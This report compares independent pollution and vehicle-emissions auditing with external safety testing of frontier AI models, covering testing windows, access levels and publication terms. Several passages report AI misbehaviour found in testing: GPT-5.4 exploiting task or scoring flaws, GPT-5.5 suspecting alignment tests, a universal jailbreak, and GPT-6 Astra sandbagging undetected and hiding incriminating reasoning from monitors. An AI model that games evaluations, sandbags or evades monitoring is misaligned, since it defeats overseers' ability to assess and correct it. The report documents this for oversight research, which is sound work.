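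Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly report from a certified auditor. The plant chose and paid the auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its air and water. An auditor could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of anyone who filed false reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

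The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and lasted two years. The researchers randomly selected about half of the plants for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
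- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely the original readings matched the repeat measurements.

The researchers also sent engineers to some of the plants still using the old system to find out how accurate it was. At these plants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would not look suspiciously good.

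Under the new system, the rate of false compliance readings fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully when the plant was not paying them, so a change of auditors does not explain the improvement.

Duflo and colleagues measured emissions themselves about six months after the last audits. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They also had the most to lose from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit.

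The trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements or the accuracy bonus, because every plant in the new system got all four. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor with a guaranteed fee could still take a bribe if nobody checked the readings. And if plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would keep bringing in business.

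### Competition among inspectors

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied the effect of competition between auditors, which the Gujarat trial did not vary. They used records of 28 million vehicle-emissions tests at 11,423 private garages in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages could compete on leniency but not on price. They had a reason to be lenient because most of them also sold repairs and servicing, and a driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to come back the next year.

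Bennett and colleagues counted the other garages within 0.2 miles (roughly two city blocks) of each garage. Each additional nearby garage was associated with a pass rate 0.07 percentage points higher, or 0.09 points after accounting for the area, the year, and the car's model, age and mileage. Only 7% of cars fail, so by their calculation one more competitor leads a garage to pass about one in every 100 cars that it should fail.

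This is an observational study, since nobody assigned competitors to garages at random. Areas with many garages might have better-maintained cars, or mechanics who learn tricks from their neighbours. Several further comparisons make competition the more likely explanation:

- Garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a university or a city police force, have no customers to lose, and they were no more lenient when other garages were nearby.
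- The link with competition was stronger for cars whose results are easier to fake. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes before a test, and the rules made this trick easier to use on cars from model year 2000 or earlier.
- Competition made little difference for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages.
- Garages in their first year of testing, which had few regular customers, responded to competition with more leniency than established ones.

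None of these comparisons shows that a garage cheated on a particular car, and organisations that run their own fleets account for only about 0.5% of the tests. But it is much harder to find another explanation for all four patterns than for the overall pass rate.

The New York results also help to interpret the Gujarat trial. The New York garages charged a fixed fee, yet those facing more competition were still more lenient, because a lenient garage could expect more business later. A fixed fee is therefore not enough to protect an examiner's independence if the client can take its next job elsewhere.

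### What carries over to AI evaluation

The two field studies concern competition between examiners, or an examiner's dependence on its client, whereas critics of AI companies worry mainly about competition between the companies being examined. These pressures can reinforce each other, because a developer hurrying to launch before a rival has more reason to prefer a quick and agreeable evaluator, who in turn has more reason to oblige if it fears being replaced.

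Even an evaluator that takes no fee depends on the developer for permission to test the next unreleased model. The AI Evaluator Forum's rule is that no payment may depend on the findings, but the evidence from the New York garages suggests that the prospect of future work can matter just as much as the fee. A developer would have less influence over what an evaluator wrote if it could not drop the evaluator after an unfavourable report.

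However, the size of these effects should not be applied to AI, because pollution auditors and garages test against a legal limit, while AI evaluators mostly have no agreed pass mark. The developer's own safety framework determines how a result affects the launch. An AI evaluator that wanted to please a client would rarely need to falsify a number, since it could choose easier tests, spend less time trying to draw out a dangerous ability, or describe a worrying result in mild language. These choices would be much harder to detect than a cluster of readings just below a limit.

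There are few AI evaluators, and a specialist in biological risks cannot replace a specialist in deception, so random assignment would often mean choosing from one or two candidates. Gujarat, by contrast, had 42 audit firms to draw on in the trial's first year, all certified to do the same work. The shortage of AI evaluators also leaves a developer with fewer lenient alternatives, and an expert evaluator with more offers than it can accept has less to fear from losing one client. That protection is weaker where outside testing is voluntary, because a developer unhappy with an evaluator can go without one. A Gujarat plant that skipped its audit risked closure, although around 30% of the plants in the trial still failed to submit a report in a given year.

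Repeat measurements are probably the easiest part of the Gujarat reform to copy, though AI systems change faster than factories. If a second evaluator tests a newer checkpoint and gets a different result, the first evaluator may have been careless, or the developer may have changed the model. The developer could solve this by keeping a copy of the model that the first evaluator tested. An independent team could then rerun a random sample of the automated tests on the same system, which the engineers in Gujarat could never do with a factory's smoke. Expert red-teaming would be harder to check this way, because two skilled people may find different flaws in the same model.

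## Launch records: testing time and access

Bennett and colleagues could study New York's garages because the state kept a record of every emissions test. Outside tests of AI models have no such public register, so the public learns how long a test took only if the developer gives the dates in a system card or the evaluator gives them in a report.

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a Substack post by miclchen, collects these statements for models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it. The post quotes the original documents, but at least one attribution is doubtful. It credits "Stein et al." with a sentence about Claude Sonnet 4.5 that appears in a footnote to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Dates that come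 only from this post are therefore provisional.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, has figures for several other models, based partly on the companies' survey answers. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says METR and Apollo Research have been able to read its models' written reasoning since GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests with Gray Swan, a company that looks for ways to attack AI models. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* also names UK AISI and Apollo Research as testers.

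### The windows on record

| Model and launch | Outside evaluator | Testing window | Access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Individual experts | Recruiting began August 2022; window not stated | Not stated | System card, quoted by miclchen |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 September | Not stated | METR's report, quoted by miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint | System card, quoted by miclchen |
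| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | Not stated | Both documents, quoted by miclchen |
| Llama 4, 2025 | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned | Future of Life Institute |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Not named | More than 3 weeks, at most 5 | Queries, with safety filters off | Future of Life Institute |
| Grok 4, 2025 | Not named | More than 5 weeks | Model without refusal training or filters | Future of Life Institute |
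| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | 10 July to 1 August | Early checkpoints, with written reasoning | miclchen; OpenAI |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | From 22 September | Early checkpoint | System card, quoted by miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 4 to 14 November | Not stated | METR's report, quoted by miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days from 13 November | Not stated | System card, quoted by miclchen |
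| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Not stated | System card, quoted by miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | Two checkpoints | System card, quoted by miclchen |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | Gray Swan, UK AISI, Apollo Research | Not checked | Not checked | OpenAI; Futurum Group |

"Not checked" means that the information may be public. Information may also be public for the autumn 2026 launches by Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, but the table leaves them out, so it cannot show whether testing windows have changed since April 2026.

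The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 show the longest continuous access any evaluator had, while each of the other rows shows a named evaluator's access. For GPT-5, 1 August is the day METR shared preliminary results, and METR may have kept its access after that.

The dates also show how long an evaluator had access to a model before launch, which may be longer than the time it spent testing. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January, 12 days before launch, but according to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that its testing window was shorter.

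### Twenty business days

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI provides a benchmark for these testing periods. Under Appendix 3.4 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), evaluation teams must have enough time to design or adapt their tests, fix errors, run the tests and analyse the results. The text gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most methods and most of the large-scale risks it covers. Appendix 3.5 extends the same conditions to independent external evaluators. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the same text, the drafters call the Code a voluntary way to comply with EU law.

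The Code allows two exceptions to outside testing. A developer can skip it for a model that is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. Among other things, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from differences too small to add to the risk. Few flagship models would qualify. A developer can also skip outside testing if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found no qualified evaluator. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

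AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, uses the same number more narrowly. The passage miclchen quotes describes at least 20 business days as "often necessary" for assessing a substantially novel system.

Charnock and colleagues treat the 20 days as a requirement of the Code for most evaluations. But the Code introduces the figure with "for example", so a developer could argue that a particular test needed less time. The Code also dates from July 2025, after several of the launches in the table. A testing window shorter than 20 days therefore doesn't necessarily break a commitment.

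Twenty business days is four weeks. It is easy to get this wrong by comparing the 20 with calendar days, in which case a three-week window of 21 days seems to pass. It contains only 15 working days. For five of the launches, the shortfall is:

| Model and evaluator | Calendar days | Working days | Working days short of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, METR | 7 | 5 | 15 |
| GPT-5, METR | 23 | 17 | 3 |
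| Claude Sonnet 4.5, UK AISI | 7 | 5 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, UK AISI | Not stated | 3 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5, SecureBio | 8 | 6 | 14 |

These counts include the first and last days of access, exclude the launch day and treat every weekday as a working day. They also assume that the "7 days" for GPT-4.5 were calendar days. Whether GPT-5 reached 20 working days depends on when METR's access ended. METR describes its evaluation as lasting three weeks, which would be 15 working days, but if it kept access until the day before launch, it had exactly 20. No plausible way of counting brings any of the other four models close to 20.

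OpenAI gives the testing time for o3 as 15 days, and METR gives it as three weeks. Both would be right if OpenAI counted only working days.

As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues could find no frontier developer that appeared to have given external evaluators more than 20 business days. But xAI told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that an evaluator had more than five weeks, or over 25 working days. Outsiders cannot easily resolve this conflict because xAI did not name the evaluator. The survey answers still have some value, since OpenAI's answer for GPT-5, between two and three weeks, is close to METR's own account.

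Developers have argued against a single standard for the length and depth of outside assessments. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that both should depend on the model, its intended use, the assessor's qualifications and the risk. It suggests that a targeted check of the developer's own work may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold. That is a good reason to spend less time on a minor update, but it does little to justify giving UK AISI three working days with a new flagship model.

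### What short windows leave out

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators who have one to three weeks can usually find only the obvious problems. Evaluators can run existing question sets and try known ways around the safeguards, but they rarely have time to design a new test, build software that lets the model work through a long task, or repeat a test that failed for technical reasons.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4 shows how much slow, manual review can change a result. METR measures the length of a task by how long a person would need to do it, and a model's time horizon is the task length it is predicted to complete at a given success rate. OpenAI reports that the first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. People then read the successful attempts and found that the model had sometimes exploited a flaw in the task or the scoring instead of doing the work. Without those attempts,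 the estimate fell to about six hours. Hurried testing can therefore overstate a model's danger as well as understate it.

The computing budget also affects what a test can find. In UK AISI's simulated cyberattacks, raising the amount of text a model could process and produce from 10 million to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. An evaluator with four weeks and a small computing budget could miss an ability that a well-funded attacker would find. The EU Code accordingly covers computing power, staff and engineering support as well as time.

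UK AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single technique that got past the safeguards on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI supplied. OpenAI changed the safeguards, but UK AISI could not verify the final version before launch. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), a commentary, concludes that the public has only OpenAI's word that the fix worked. OpenAI says its other outside testers confirmed that the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. Whether or not the fix worked, UK AISI needed time to test it. More days at the start would not have solved this problem, and a count of total days would not show whether UK AISI had any time after the fix.

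A longer window can also make this problem worse, because an early checkpoint may differ too much from the final model. Letting testers start early and also spend a few days with the final version would address both problems, but it would mean more work for everyone.

### What deeper access reveals

Access can be shallow even when there is plenty of time. Charnock and colleagues define three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which combine access to the model with information about it. They class access to the model's written reasoning as black-box, whereas Brundage and colleagues class it as grey-box. Every depth of access recorded in the table of launches falls within Charnock and colleagues' black-box category.

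| Access | What evaluators can do | What they can find | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None before launch | Use the finished product | Problems any customer could find | Abilities hidden by safeguards, and any danger before release |
| AL1: black-box, minimal information | Query checkpoints and a helpful-only variant, read the reasoning, switch filters off | Obvious dangerous abilities; whether the model refused or failed | Rare behaviour and hidden triggers |
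| AL2: grey-box, substantial information | Also see the probability of each output, train the model on their own data, see how filters respond | Unlikely outputs, abilities that more training brings out, weak points in filters | Behaviour that shows only in the model's internal activity |
| AL3: white-box, comprehensive information | Also inspect and alter internal activity, choose the goal of further training, examine filters directly | Hidden abilities and signs of deliberate underperformance | Anything that current methods cannot detect in the internals |

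One advantage of grey-box access over black-box access is that evaluators can measure rare answers with fewer queries. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in every 1,000 attempts. A black-box evaluator who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.999^100), and needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An evaluator who can see the model's probabilities could read the 0.1% from a single query. The advantage is smaller for long answers, because a model can phrase the same dangerous instructions in many ways.

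Grey-box access also lets evaluators train the model further on their own examples. A model that refuses to explain a dangerous procedure, or explains it badly, may do much better after a little extra training. Testing the model after this training gives evaluators a better estimate of the most it could do if someone stole it or removed its safeguards.

An evaluator with white-box access can calculate which small change to a prompt, or to the model's internal activity, would push the model towards a forbidden answer, while a black-box tester has to guess. White-box access also lets evaluators train a simple detector on the internal activity to look for signs of lying or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

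Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, shows why the depth of access matters more as models improve. OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might block its release or lead developers to remove some of its knowledge. The model answered almost every question correctly, which is reassuring on its own, but Apollo could also read its reasoning. In 52% of attempts, compared with 0% of runs without the threat, Apollo found at least moderate signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). An evaluator who saw only the answers would have missed this reason for caution.

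Written reasoning may become less useful to evaluators. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could sandbag without being caught. The company found Astra better behaved overall than its predecessor, but concluded that auditors need methods that go beyond reading a model's reasoning. Evaluators would need access nearer to AL3 to use such methods.

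The evidence for AL3 comes mostly from models whose weights anyone can download. When Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, external evaluators had not yet tried white-box methods on a leading closed model. Nobody had compared what the same evaluators found with different levels of access to one closed model, so the size of the benefit from greater access is unknown.

Parts of AL2 had precedents. Developers had at times let outsiders train models on their own data or see output probabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic had also given UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety filters, along with internal details such as known weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly within reach for frontier developers.

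Charnock and colleagues' levels are less realistic about time. Even AL1, which they call current best practice, includes at least 20 business days. Of the dated windows in the table, only GPT-5's could be that long, and only on the most generous count. They acknowledge that they relied on public information, so actual practice may differ from their levels.

A developer can also help an evaluator by sharing its training data, its own test results, details of the safeguards, or its deployment plans. At the lowest level of sharing, the evaluator gets only a yes or no on some points. During the GPT-5 evaluation, for example, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Full internal reports would let an evaluator check such an assurance, but evaluators with a one-week window would struggle to read them. Better access can make up for some lost time,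 since seeing the model's output probabilities reduces the number of queries needed, but it cannot fully replace time because most additional kinds of access take time to use.

Some useful outside work involves little or no direct testing, so a table of testing windows would not show its influence. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights, OpenAI trained a version of it to be as dangerous as possible to see what a malicious user could achieve. Few outsiders could have repeated this experiment, so the company asked outside reviewers to assess its methods and results over several weeks. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), their advice changed the final training process, and the company published its reasons for rejecting some recommendations.

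Deeper access takes up staff time and can also expose a developer's secrets. An evaluator could use output probabilities to work out a model's size and design. Evaluators who work for several developers might also carry know-how from one to another without meaning to. The usual precaution is to keep the model on the developer's servers and let evaluators use the deeper tools remotely.

### Who decides what evaluators publish

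OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with evaluators. It describes them as illustrative, so individual contracts may differ. The main terms are:

- Evaluators sign a non-disclosure agreement.
- They may use their work for non-commercial research, but OpenAI must approve any publication in writing beforehand.
- Confidential material includes unreleased models and their outputs, the evaluator's own results, and the terms of the contract.
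- In one excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

The company also offers to pay evaluators, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. It says that no payment depends on the results.

OpenAI says it reviews evaluators' publications to protect confidential information and check facts. It says that non-disclosure agreements allow it to share material it would otherwise withhold, and that it tries to let evaluators publish without exposing its intellectual property. METR's and Irregular's reports on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's report on o1 all appeared after such a review, so OpenAI does sometimes give permission. Outsiders cannot tell how often it refuses or asks for changes, because they cannot see unpublished reports.

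The approval clause is broader than the stated reasons for it, since the excerpt does not limit OpenAI to objections about confidentiality or accuracy. OpenAI's later agreement with Apollo Research does set limits on redaction.

The definition of an unreleased model includes versions and snapshots that the public never received. Evaluators usually test checkpoints, so their results can remain confidential even after the finished model is on sale. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators may publish without approval if they run their tests on the released model. Evaluators who want to publish freely therefore have to repeat their tests after launch, when the findings can no longer affect the decision to release.

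Other companies' terms vary, according to the institute. Anthropic and xAI let evaluators publish after a review and possible redactions. Google DeepMind let outside groups choose their own methods for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its staff rated the severity of the findings and wrote the reports. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said that evaluators could publish without its approval once the model was released. Developers can therefore choose not to require prior review, although Z.ai may have had less to protect.

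The EU Code also bars developers from storing or analysing evaluators' test questions and the model's answers without permission. Otherwise a developer could train its next model on the questions, which would make the tests useless.

These contracts help explain the gaps in the launch record. If the length of access is part of a confidential agreement, an evaluator may need permission to reveal it.

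### Has testing time declined?

OpenAI launched GPT-4 seven months after it began recruiting experts to test it, but did not say how long any of them had access. Comparing those seven months with the eight days for GPT-5.5 therefore does not establish that testing time has fallen sharply, although the Financial Times has reported that OpenAI shortened its tests. The dates for GPT-4o also don't show how much time each tester had. Red-teamers worked on it from early March 2024 until late June, including about ten weeks before its launch on 13 May, but that is the length of the whole campaign, and individual testers may have spent a few hours on it.

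Campaigns of this kind continued after GPT-4o. Microsoft's red team, with more than 70 experts, spent several weeks on GPT-5. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, so its team is not independent. GPT-4's whole campaign consisted of improvised testing by a large group, whereas SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5 involved prepared tests by one specialist team.

METR's work on OpenAI's models gives a fairer comparison, because the evaluator and the developer stay the same:

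| OpenAI model | METR's window in working days |
|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | 5 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | 10 to 15 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 15 to 20 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | 9 |

The time METR had to test OpenAI's models at least tripled between early 2025 and August of that year, then fell. METR may simply have needed less time for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, because it was an update to a model family METR already knew. Five launches are too few to establish a rise, but they are evidence against a steady decline in testing time at OpenAI over that period.

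Anthropic's record suggests the opposite, though on even less evidence. UK AISI had five working days with Claude Sonnet 4.5, about six with Claude Opus 4.5 and three with Claude Opus 4.6. CAISI had one week for each of the last two launches, so if a tighter schedule at Anthropic shortened UK AISI's window, it did not affect both institutes equally.

Unpublished testing windows could change either picture. miclchen lists only tests with a published length, and many tests have none. Developers may be more willing to publish a window they are proud of, which would make the listed windows longer than is typical. But evaluators often mention a short window to explain why their results are uncertain, which would make the listed windows shorter than is typical. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

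From 2024 to April 2026, most testing windows with known dates at OpenAI and Anthropic lasted between three and ten working days, well below the yardstick of 20. The launch records are weaker evidence about trends, and do not show that windows were getting steadily shorter across the industry.

The launch records contain even less evidence about rivalry. None of them records how close managers thought the nearest competitor was, which is what matters in the Armstrong model. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 come closest to a matched pair because they had the same developer and evaluator and launched about ten weeks apart. But the second launch differed in more than one way, and the dates alone cannot separate the effect of a competitor's schedule from that of a late checkpoint or a shortage of evaluators. Anthropic reportedly described UK AISI's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as done at "fairly short notice".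 That suggests the company's timetable limited the testing, but a company without rivals can also hand over a model late.

Developers and evaluators could make the record much more informative by also publishing, for each test, when the checkpoint was ready, how many days the evaluator asked for, and how many it got. For example, if the checkpoint had been ready for a month before evaluators received it, late training could not explain a short testing period.

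## Studies of published documents

Researchers have also studied what companies publish about their models, such as system cards, safety frameworks and answers to surveys. These studies cover more companies than the launch records do, and some reassess the same companies each year. But they can only count what someone chose to disclose, so they miss confidential testing, and they measure how open a company is more reliably than how careful it is.

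### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their flagship models. (A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. All frontier models are of this kind.) The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point:

- 34 cover the resources used to build the model, such as training data and computing power.
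- 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and its release.
- 36 cover what happens after release, such as how people use the model and how the company enforces its rules.

Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Each company then had a week to respond to its draft scores, and the corrections and new disclosures raised scores by almost 10 points on average.

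Companies earn points for disclosure rather than good practice, so a company that names an outside evaluator earns the same point whether the evaluator had the model for three days or three weeks.

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. In Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), members of the team describe the latest change as a fall from 58 to 40, but ask readers to keep the new criteria in mind. These criteria seriously weaken the comparison, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Another 55 were new, and the team built the remaining 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging old ones. Many became stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point for clearly describing several things its model could do, even in terms as broad as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

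The set of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI entered the index in 2025 and scored between 14 and 32. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall. The 2024 average included five companies that the team did not score again.

The evidence behind the scores also changed, though less obviously. In 2024 every company in the index wrote its own report for the researchers, and these reports disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which accounted for much of the rise from 37 to 58. In 2025 the team asked 23 companies for reports and got seven. It compiled reports for six others, including Anthropic and xAI, from public sources and left out the remaining ten. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the other six averaged 25. Companies that decline to write a report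 are probably more secretive, but outsiders can also overlook what a company has published. An AI search tool that the team used alongside its own researchers found information they had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company.

Some companies did become less open. Meta submitted a report in both years, but its score fell from 60 to 31, and it published no technical report for Llama 4. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Mistral's fall from 55 to 18 is harder to interpret because it stopped submitting a report. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's results page, notes that IBM and Writer raised their scores significantly under the new criteria. The index is therefore good evidence of a decline at particular companies, but the 17-point drop does not reliably measure a decline across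 the industry.

No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by mid-November 2026. The 2025 scores cover the flagship models of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which newer models have since replaced.

### Outside testing in the transparency scores

Five of the 100 indicators cover risks, and two of those concern outside testing. One asks whether the company discloses which external entities evaluated the model before release, and the other asks whether it names the parties it contracted to evaluate risks. The results for the contracting indicator and some related ones were:

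| What the company discloses | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of its capability tests | 12 |
| Results of risk tests, done before release and published with the model | 4 |
| Names of the outside parties it contracts to test for risks | 5 |
| Code and prompts that let outsiders repeat its risk tests | 1 |
| Whether it gives outsiders special access, and roughly how many | 2 |

The five companies that name their contractors are AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba do not, but outside groups may still have tested their models. Google DeepMind, for example, had unnamed outside groups test Gemini 2.5 Pro.

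The gap between 12 companies and four is probably the most useful result on competition. Wan and colleagues attribute it to incentives. Capability results help a company present its product as better than a competitor's, while published risk results can expose it to lawsuits. If they are right, competition encourages companies to publish capability results but not risk results. In the formal models, news about capability, which is mostly what the companies publish, can make a close race more dangerous, while evidence of precautions can make it safer.

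Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored much higher. IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon averaged about 68 points overall, and the other nine companies averaged less than 30. On the five risk indicators, the four averaged 60% and the other nine 20%. All four wrote their own reports, but so did Google, Meta and OpenAI, whose scores averaged in the mid-thirties, so self-reporting does not explain the gap.

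This fits the idea that competition can improve safety when customers can reward it. But there are other explanations, and four companies are a small sample. IBM puts the full cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, so it may have less to protect than a developer spending far more on a frontier model. Amazon, with 39 points, was no more open than the average company. The sample may also be skewed, because one of the companies that declined to take part argued that this sort of transparency does not suit firms that sell to businesses. If the researchers had scored more such firms, the gap might have been smaller.

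### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, whose survey supplied some of the testing windows in the launch records, publishes grades for AI companies about twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in the areas they knew best.

The institute also campaigns on AI policy. It organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. One of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed that statement, so a company can lose credit for disagreeing with the institute. The experts, not the institute, award the grades, but some of them are also campaigners, such as Sneha Revanur, who leads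 the advocacy group Encode. The campaigning matters less for the grades on testing, because the superintelligence indicator is in a different part of the index.

Three indicators cover outside testing: independent review, pre-deployment testing, and bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. For the first, the experts consider whether third parties check the quality and accuracy of the developer's own safety evaluations. For the second, they consider whether unaffiliated experts get meaningful access before release. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the evidence sheet for the previous edition, also covers each evaluator's scope of work and freedom to publish. In 2026 the institute's survey added questions about evaluators' financial and governance ties to the developer.

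The experts do not grade the three indicators separately. They give a single grade for risk assessment, which also covers the developer's internal tests, and they decide for themselves how much weight each indicator deserves. A change in that grade therefore need not reflect a change in outside testing. The overall grades were:

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer 2026 score, out of 4.3 | Answered the 2026 survey |
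|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ in the text, C in the table | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

Between Summer 2025 and Summer 2026, the top three companies' grades rose slightly and xAI's fell. The top three made their gains in the first half of that period. Since the winter edition, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have kept their grades, and the institute marks OpenAI as slightly down.

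Small changes in these scores mean very little. The overall score is the average of six areas, so if every expert raised a company's grade in one area by one step, such as from C to C+, its overall score would rise by 0.05. The panel also gained a member in 2026, and the institute added two indicators. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how far the experts disagreed.

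The fall at xAI is too large to dismiss in this way, but it reflects weak testing, less disclosure and harms after launch, so it is not simply a measure of outside testing. For the first time, the company did not answer the survey, and an earlier survey was the only source for the long testing window it claimed for Grok 4. Both of the new indicators, on major safety incidents and military use, belong to the area on current harms, where xAI received an F. Reviewers in that area criticised the company over reports that people had used Grok to create sexual images of real people, including minors. In risk assessment it received a D-, and one reviewer pointed to large gaps in its tests, including a lack of data on whether its models can carry out AI research.

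In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, the reviewers' comments are more informative about outside testing than the grades. *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) recommended that Google DeepMind invest more in third-party tests for dangerous abilities and be more open about them. A year later, reviewers credited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with established outside testing partnerships and praised OpenAI in particular for the breadth of its testing. But they found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its own evaluations, and they noted that Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered to pay outside testers.

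Timing was another weakness. Only OpenAI explained how its outside tests related to internal deployment, and it disclosed that outsiders did not finish testing until staff had used the model widely for some time. The other companies may do the same without disclosing it, so OpenAI's openness may have made it look worse than its competitors on this point.

The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and must assume official reports are true. It can therefore mistake poor disclosure for poor practice, or miss poor practice when a document is well written.

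### Who runs the tests and who pays

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* is narrower and uses counts instead of expert judgement. It lists every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards and identifies which organisation ran each one and who funded that organisation. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves.

That is about seven evaluations per card, roughly five internal and two external. This split does not show that outsiders did too little, because developers have to test their models repeatedly during training and nobody has established what share of tests should be external. A quick run of an existing question set and several weeks of expert red-teaming also each count as one evaluation.

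The reliability of these counts depends on what the system cards report. Brundage and colleagues found that the format, content and style of public reporting varied with the developer, the evaluator and the individual assessment. One card might describe a group of biological tests as a single evaluation, and another might list each test separately. Some evaluators publish details that the system card leaves out, and some tests remain confidential. Brundage and colleagues also mention analyses that found a decline in the quality of reporting, but did not measure the trend themselves.

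The same few outside evaluators appeared in several developers' cards, and developers helped fund some of the organisations that tested their models. The rest of the funding came largely from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. It was more concentrated than the researchers would expect by chance.

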